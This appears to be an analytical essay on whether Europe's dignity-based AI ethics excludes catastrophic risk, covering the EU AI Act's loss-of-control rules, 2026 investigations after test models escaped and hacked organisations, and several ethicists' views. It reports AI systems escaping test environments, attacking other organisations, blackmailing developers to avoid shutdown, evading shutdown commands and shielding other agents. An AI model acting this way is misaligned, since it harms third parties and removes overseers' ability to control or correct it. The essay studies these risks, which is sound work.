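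The provider of such a model has to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties fall on the company that makes the model, as the argument about crumple zones suggests they should.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI are among the signatories that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

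1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
2. loss of control
3. cyber offence
4. harmful manipulation.

It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking behaviour. The ethics bodies left out almost exactly this case. Loss of control in this sense doesn't require the model to have intentions or feelings.

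Signatories to the Code promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to go on developing or offering a model only if its risk stays within that level. That commitment would pass the deletion test, because most of the Code's safety chapter would have no purpose without catastrophic risks. But each company sets its own level, subject to the Commission's supervision, and Jonas would surely have objected to letting the company that takes the risk decide how much is acceptable.

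### The first investigations

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could at first only engage with companies informally. As Lawfare explains, it has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

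Two days before these powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked other organisations, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By late August, more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

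In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered three topics. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one was security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

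By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that officially the Commission was still assessing their replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations in the EU.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research before release, which could include the OpenAI model that did most of the damage, since OpenAI never planned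 to sell it.

However, the Act tells providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, and its introductory recitals say that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easier to make for models that were already on sale or being prepared for sale. If the companies win, the EU's rule about loss of control won't apply at the stage where the clearest examples have occurred.

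### One framework or two?

The recitals suggest that the two sets of rules have different origins. One recital draws on the expert group's 2019 guidelines and describes human oversight as part of developing AI that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control. This is also the Group on Ethics' reasoning. Article 14 takes its form from product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a machine meets certain requirements before selling it.

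The recital on systemic risk, in quite different language, says that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to risks including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase about control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The recital also refers to models that copy themselves, in wording close to that of a code of conduct the G7 countries had issued two days before the declaration.

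The drafting history also shows that the AI Act's category of systemic risk did not come from extending human oversight to more powerful systems. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, already contained Article 14 and its stop button but had no special rules for general-purpose models. The member states and then the European Parliament added such rules after 2021, and negotiators settled on the category of systemic risk in December 2023.

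The Act mostly contains two frameworks side by side. They are connected in some ways, since the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and the Act as a whole aims to protect health, safety and those rights together. Losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, as the Code describes it, is also very nearly losing the abilities that Article 14 requires. But the recitals never state that connection. The evidence for the integration claim therefore shows that the two sets of ideas are compatible, though little of it shows that one led to the other.

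The law covers both kinds of risk, but the Code does not treat them equally. Its first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and the final version kept only the four named above as compulsory. The European Commission still mentions threats to fundamental rights alongside loss of control when it summarises the duties, which makes the two look more equal than they are.

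France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models most strongly, proposing in November 2023 that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. They wanted the law to govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and they were worried about European companies such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, but they did not object on grounds of human dignity.

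## Does Europe lack rival camps because catastrophe is left out?

Leaving out catastrophe is probably not why Europe lacks rival camps. In the autumn of 2026, several people who judge AI by dignity and human rights talked publicly about catastrophe. They disagreed about how much attention it deserves, but they mostly blamed the same companies and wanted similar rules, and did not divide into an ethics camp and a safety camp.

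Part of the exclusion claim is that Europe's ethics bodies get on well because nobody mentions catastrophic risk, the one subject that would divide them. If that is true, we would expect people who warn of catastrophe to draw attacks from others who share their moral language, and the two sides to start making different demands of governments.

The months after the break-in at Hugging Face are a fair test because the subject was hard to avoid by then. But the period is short, and most of the evidence is speeches and interviews by individuals, who don't have to agree on a common text.

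### Türk and Buyx

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, is the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In *HRC63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September, Türk (2026) agreed with people in the AI industry who fear that the most advanced systems might become "an existential risk to humanity". He said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He wanted the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, with independent verification.

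In the same passage he asked governments to consider what AI does to jobs, democracy and the environment, and he named AI's relationship to human agency as a priority for the coming years. He offered human rights as a way to address all of these problems. This is more or less the integration claim in practice, although he didn't explain which rights extinction would violate or how likely a risk has to be before states must act. He also relied on the judgement of people in the industry.

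Türk's office described the danger in milder terms. The risks it listed included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. These are closer to the risks in the German Ethics Council's discussion of infrastructure than to human extinction.

His red lines would still be new for Europe. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the bans in the EU's AI Act, such as those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, all concern how people use AI on other people. None of them limits what a system may be capable of. Such a limit would be hard to write, because whether a model escapes depends on both its abilities and how well its developer has contained it.

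Alena Buyx, who chaired the German Ethics Council when it published its 2023 opinion, spoke to the Funke newspaper group a week after Türk's speech. According to the agency report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken*, she said that scientists had warned of uncontrollable risks for many years and that these warnings were not hysterical. She took especially seriously the reports of AI agents that leave their secure environments, coordinate and attack platforms, because hospitals, energy suppliers or waterworks could be next. She said this was not an abstract future scenario to shrug off. She also said companies should get their systems reliably under control before they race any further, and should disclose what they are developing.

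At the Council's launch in 2023, Buyx had denied that future machines could act with intentions in the full sense. Her warning about waterworks is consistent with this, since software can shut one down without intending to. Her demand that companies take responsibility also comes directly from the Council's opinion. Only her sense of the danger's urgency seems to have changed. But she was speaking as a former chair, so her remarks don't commit the Council. In the agency's account, she warned of very serious damage but didn't mention extinction.

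### The Vatican's two answers

The Catholic Church isn't an ethics body in the sense used here, but it defends human dignity as firmly as any such body. Its two main texts on AI treat human survival differently.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that covers catastrophic risk in a short passage on autonomous weapons. The departments wrote that it is only a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They reported that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to entire regions or even to humanity, and said this danger demands serious attention.

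Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, in May 2026. He had called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity, and in the encyclical he denounces the "culture of power" behind the AI race, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. *AI needs to be disarmed* quotes him explaining that disarming AI means "preventing it from dominating humanity", which could be read to include preventing a system that nobody can stop.

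Häggström disagrees with that reading in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He complains that the encyclical never discusses the existential risk from a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. He finds the omission bizarre in such a wide-ranging document (about 42,300 words in English), though he adds that it is "far from unique" in writing on AI ethics. He looks for the reason in the paragraph where Leo describes what AI is. If he is right, the pope left out this risk because of his view of machines, which is much like the argument that software cannot act.

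The Vatican named catastrophic risk in one text and omitted it from a much longer one sixteen months later. Both texts rest on dignity, so dignity can't explain the difference.

### Judith Simon's different danger

Judith Simon, who teaches ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg, was spokesperson for the working group behind the Council's 2023 opinion and later became the Council's deputy chair. In October 2026 the Berlin newspaper taz asked her whether AI was as great a danger as climate change and war (Bergt, 2026, *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*). She said she found this hard to quantify, and that AI was clearly a danger, but in a different way from how people usually present it. She added that the public debate was mainly about frontier models.

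Three years earlier, in *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023), an interview with the German foreign policy magazine IP, she said that AI systems learn from old data and carry its injustices into the future. When software predicts who will repay a loan or commit a crime, people who are already disadvantaged suffer most. She didn't share the fear that AI could take over the world. She worried most about people who rush immature technology onto the market for profit and leave others to deal with the consequences, and less about AI somehow developing by itself.

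She reacted differently to the two public warnings of 2023. Her first reaction to the March letter was that a pause button would be good, realistic or not. She knew some of the early signatories from joint research but distrusted others, such as Elon Musk. She called the May statement on extinction a great annoyance, because people who had pushed ChatGPT onto the market were behaving as if they had nothing to do with it. In a later interview with Sommer, in *Denken bleibt Pflicht*, she called it doubly negligent to release an unfinished system and then stir up fears of AI.

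So Simon objects mainly to who is warning and to what they leave out. Her criticism of the companies is nearly the same as Buyx's. It also fits the Hugging Face incident surprisingly well, since even people who don't believe in a machine takeover can condemn OpenAI for running its tests without the protections it used for customers and leaving another company's staff to clean up.

Her remedies are also fairly close to Türk's. She told IP that lawmakers regulate the people who develop and use AI rather than AI itself, that penalties have to hurt, and that the world would ultimately need a global agreement. She and Türk would probably disagree about what that agreement should cover first.

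### AlgorithmWatch's case against AGI as a focus

The most careful of these objections is in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from highly powerful systems. They object to the attention given to superintelligence and AGI while capable models already need governing, and to the two schools of thought they hold responsible for it, longtermism and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good).

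Loi and colleagues argue first that many people treat AGI as inevitable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build it. Once everyone accepts that AGI is coming, the public can ask only how to align it, not what kinds of AI it wants. This is a good point about politics, but it doesn't apply to everyone who fears AGI. The paper cites Yudkowsky as a pessimistic example of determinism, yet he wants governments to stop large training runs, which would make no sense if he thought AGI was unavoidable.

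Loi and colleagues also criticise false precision. Unlike car crashes, human extinction has no past cases from which to calculate a risk, so surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements and present them as probabilities. Longtermists then multiply these probabilities by an almost unlimited number of future people, which makes any harm to people alive today look trivial. Their example of a 1% chance of disaster is not the best choice, because a 1% risk of extinction would deserve urgent attention even if nobody counted future generations.

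They also suspect that longtermists prefer dangers with short, simple causes because these are easier to model, though they admit this needs more research. Their counterexample is a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals. The chain gives people who care only about catastrophe a reason to defend human rights.

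Loi and colleagues' central argument is that dignity, in Kant's sense of moral worth, can't be added up into a quantity that outweighs present duties. A calculation that includes trillions of future lives isn't neutral, because it leaves out whatever can't be counted, such as a violation of someone's basic rights. Anyone who accepts Kant's distinction between dignity and price should agree. However, this argument rules out only one way of ranking catastrophic risks and still leaves room to consider them. The German constitutional court also refuses to treat dignity as a quantity, yet it recognises a duty to protect people from improbable disasters.

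Finally, they think the focus suits AI companies. They argue that a company's profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so the company can fund research on extinction and look responsible without paying for any harm it does now. This argument was more convincing in September 2025 than it is today. The break-ins in summer 2026 took up other organisations' time and money and led to questions from the European Commission, and a rule barring companies from continuing until their systems are under control would directly threaten their business.

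In one passage, Loi and colleagues do seem to describe two rival camps. They write that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermist frameworks dominate, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They may be right about strict longtermists. But Türk and Buyx didn't appeal to trillions of future people, so nothing in their warnings would override anybody's rights.

AlgorithmWatch acknowledges long-term risk, but this has little effect on the work the paper describes. The paper lists fundamental rights impact assessments, studies of election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and investigations of data centres, discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues also promise robust guardrails for an uncertain future, but none of the listed projects would help to contain a system that evades its operators.

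### Does catastrophe distract from present harm?

Many critics object more simply that talk about the end of the world distracts from harm that is already happening. In *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, a comment in taz, Sander (2026) calls the extinction claim ridiculous and the real threat much more immediate. The newspaper's headline called the warnings a diversion by the AI company Anthropic. *Forget the killing machine*, published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, criticises an article for quoting a 25% probability of AI destroying humanity without any context. It argues that, meanwhile, the automated systems that help decide who gets credit or which posts stay online remain invisible.

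In three experiments reported in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether readers' attention works like this. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned people more throughout. This counts against the objection as a claim about public opinion. The results are less informative about parliaments and newspapers, where time or space given to one subject isn't available for another.

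The EU's Code of Practice is better evidence for the objection, because its drafters made discrimination an optional risk and kept loss of control compulsory. Concern about catastrophe may not have caused that decision, but a company with limited safety staff will naturally assign them to the compulsory risks.

It is harder to tell whether AI safety takes money from research on present harms. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, an American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Critics tend to assume that some of this would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination or surveillance, but a donor who lost interest in AI safety might well have bought malaria nets instead.

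The two concerns also share many remedies. Independent experts who can examine a model can check it for both bias and a tendency to evade shutdown. Liability rules protect both an applicant whose claim a faulty system rejected and a hospital whose network an AI agent disabled. Some remedies address only one concern, such as an audit of benefits decisions or a ban on models that copy themselves. But governments can usually afford both kinds, and the worry about distraction seems a better reason to insist on both than to leave catastrophe out.

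A related suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (Fersen, 2026), an essay on the blog of a discussion group named after the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler, traces this idea in Germany to a 2023 comment that called AI hype the best marketing that technology companies could wish for. Fersen agrees that companies sell superintelligence as a promise. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, announced in July 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. But Fersen thinks people who dismiss the danger as marketing adopt an argument from those who want AI to develop faster.

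That seems right but incomplete. Zuckerberg also rejected a slowdown in September 2026, so the companies don't all profit from the same message. A company can have selfish reasons to issue a true warning. Its motives affect how carefully we should check the warning, but they don't determine whether it is true. The most important evidence comes from sources with other interests, such as Hugging Face's account of the attack on its servers.

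Some critics want to see evidence. In a Profil interview, *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business complained that none of the "gurus" had explained what in their data pointed to an approaching superintelligence. Her demand is fair, and anyone could make it whatever their view of human dignity. Such evidence is easier to provide for loss of control than for superintelligence, because investigators can now study systems that have escaped.

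### Hagendorff's gradual loss of control

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most powerful models. He proposed almost unrestricted access for outside teams to the leading American companies, common rules among democracies, and worldwide coordination of the pace of development, including a possible halt if risks appeared. The Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with expert comments, asked for the opinions of nine researchers, including computer scientists, a virologist and lawyers, among them Voeneky.

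In its summary of Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, the center reports that the researchers found the proposals sensible but unfinished, and the risks real but hardly quantifiable. A summary of nine people's views may well hide some differences. On the same day, the public radio station Deutschlandfunk reported in its overview *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) that some experts thought the warnings of extinction exaggerated.

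Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart gave the most useful answer for comparing ethics and safety. He wrote that people lose control over AI gradually, not in a single event. They hand decisions to systems that have tools to act online and whose individual outputs nobody checks any more. Eventually they lack the time or the technical means to take those decisions back. In experiments, agents already get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from being shut down and pursue goals beyond their instructions. He called the Hugging Face incident an example of this, not an outlier.

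He thinks the harm stays small while such systems have little reach, and grows as they gain autonomy and access. He considers a sudden takeover unlikely, but thinks that as long as we can't make AI follow rules reliably, we will probably lose control gradually through a series of small incidents.

This account begins with a case like that of the welfare clerk who accepts a score without checking it and ends with a system that nobody can stop, so it connects the two cases that the exclusion claim keeps apart. It also resembles the German Ethics Council's warning about tipping points, but Hagendorff adds a possibility the Council left out, that the systems themselves may obstruct people who try to intervene.

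Delegating to AI without checking makes both everyday failures and catastrophes more likely, but one doesn't necessarily lead to the other. A clerk who trusts a score too much doesn't make an attack on a hospital more likely, and a company could lose control of a research model even in a country where officials check every decision.

Hagendorff also rejected the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He called such numbers false precision, because no method produces them and no data support them. So he shares AlgorithmWatch's objection and the main complaint in the Karlsruhe review, but he still wants governments to act. He supports the direction of Amodei's proposals but doubts they will work, because Amodei makes them depend on the United States extending its lead over China, and an arms race is hard to combine with a coordinated slowdown.

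Hagendorff's own position has changed. In *KI-Alarmismus zwischen Spekulation und Selbstüberhöhung* (2023), he wrote that existential risks had gained prominence without objective justification, and asked for more realism. In August 2025 he led a research group on the ethics of generative AI, according to Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025). A year later the center listed him as the leader of a group on AI safety at the same Stuttgart institute. He seems to have changed his view of the evidence, and perhaps of what his field should be called, while keeping his dislike of doomsday figures. In the United States, the new label could make it look as if he had switched sides.

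### Camps or differences of emphasis?

Rival camps involve more than disagreement. In the American quarrel, the sides have separate conferences and funders, and people look down on the other side's work. Rival camps also tend to want different things from governments, so the table compares what the people discussed here have asked for.

| Who | Main danger | Extinction or takeover | Main demand |
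|---|---|---|---|
| Türk | Systems that escape or resist shutdown, and effects on jobs and democracy | Extinction possible | Red lines and independent verification |
| Buyx | Agents that attack hospitals, energy or water | Not mentioned in the agency report | Control before further racing, and disclosure |
| Simon | Old injustice carried forward, and immature products | Did not share the takeover fear in 2023 | Painful penalties and eventually a global agreement |
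| AlgorithmWatch | Harm to rights and democracy | Wrong focus, though long-term risk is real | Accountability and rights assessments |
| Hagendorff | Gradual loss of control | Sudden takeover unlikely | More safety research and people able to test models |

The entries in the second and third columns differ a good deal, but the demands in the last column are mostly compatible, and a government could adopt nearly all of them in one law. Simon and Buyx are the best comparison, because they worked on the same opinion for the same council and later stressed different dangers. They differed in emphasis, since neither accused the other of betraying human dignity and both held the companies responsible.

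AlgorithmWatch comes nearest to a camp, and its opponents are mostly American and British. It argues with Altman, Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, among others, but not with Buyx or the German Ethics Council. Sander's comment is more hostile, but it too is aimed at technology companies. When Europeans attack the safety camp, their targets are often outside Europe.

Ethicists who warn about AI are not isolated either. The University of Lucerne's *Where's the 'AI' Greta?* (2026) describes an interview in which Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, who bases his AI ethics on human rights, explained why warning about AI is not scaremongering.

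The sharper dispute in Germany was over how fast to develop AI. On 14 September, according to headlines in Unternehmen-Heute, the Green politician Konstantin von Notz demanded a moratorium on new AI applications, while the federal government opposed throttling AI development in Europe. Someone who worries about discrimination could support von Notz as easily as someone who worries about extinction. This dispute divides people who want to restrain AI companies from people who fear falling behind, and it puts most of the ethicists on the same side.

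This evidence weakens the claim that Europe lacks rival camps because catastrophe is left out, without quite refuting it. People who share the language of dignity heard catastrophe discussed and did not quarrel over it. But they spoke separately, and when the EU's expert group had to agree on a common text in 2018 and 2019, its members argued about AGI until their last meeting. Leaving catastrophe out may therefore have prevented disputes over some official documents, though this effect would be local and too small to explain why a whole continent lacks rival camps.

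### Other reasons for the calm

Consensus procedures hide disagreement more than they prevent it. When every member has to accept every sentence, members settle a dispute with vague wording or leave the point out, and readers see no conflict. This explanation fits the 2019 guidelines well but the German Ethics Council less well, because the Council publishes its divisions when members can't agree. In 2011, thirteen members supported limited permission for genetic tests on embryos before implantation, and eleven wanted a ban. Both groups appealed to dignity, and they were divided partly over dignity itself, since they disagreed about what protection an embryo deserves. The case shows that people who share a commitment to dignity can still form opposed groups, even over a question that doesn't involve catastrophe.

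The narrow questions that European ethics bodies ask explain the lack of rival camps better than the omission of catastrophe does. When the Deutscher Ethikrat presented its 2023 opinion, it summed up its message as "AI must not replace people" and then asked, area by area, who was affected and how far. People can give the same answer to that question whether or not they fear extinction. The bodies' legal mandates would have allowed a more divisive question. But a council that receives a general request and has members from medicine, law and theology will understandably choose questions its members know something about.

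The lack of money and jobs is probably the most important reason. A camp needs people who can make a career in it, and in September 2026 Hagendorff said that Germany had no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense. Germany also trained almost nobody who could test models independently. In the United States and Britain, donors have paid for research institutes and fellowships since well before ChatGPT. Loi and colleagues describe how one such fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. Few ethicists in Berlin or Vienna faced rivals with comparable funding and political access.

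Some organisations in continental Europe do work on catastrophic AI risk, however. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe has run a project on whether uncontrollable AI is an existential risk, described in its *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, and its researchers reached a sceptical conclusion. In Paris, the French Center for AI Safety helped to start a call for international red lines in September 2025, which more than 200 prominent people signed. These organisations are small and recent compared with their American counterparts, so they are better evidence that the subject could become established in Europe than that it already is.

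Distance from the companies may also help explain the lack of rival camps. American firms build most frontier models, so a German ethicist who fears discrimination and one who fears loss of control have the same opponent abroad. In San Francisco, many safety researchers work for the companies that ethics researchers criticise, which makes it easier to regard them as part of the problem. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because continental Europe also differs from the United States in funding and moral vocabulary. Comparing Britain with Germany doesn't settle the matter, because Britain has both more safety funding and less attachment to dignity as a legal foundation, and either could explain why the quarrel is easier to find there.

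Europe may also lack rival camps partly because the people who might disagree don't read each other's work, as seems to be the case in the international research literature.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If Europe lacks rival camps because catastrophe went undiscussed, the arguments of autumn 2026 should produce them even without new funding. If money and careers matter more, camps should appear only once Europe has enough people who specialise in catastrophe. Fersen expects the American dispute to reach Europe in 2027. It could arrive through hiring, if universities create professorships in AI safety within computer science departments and the new professors have little contact with ethicists.
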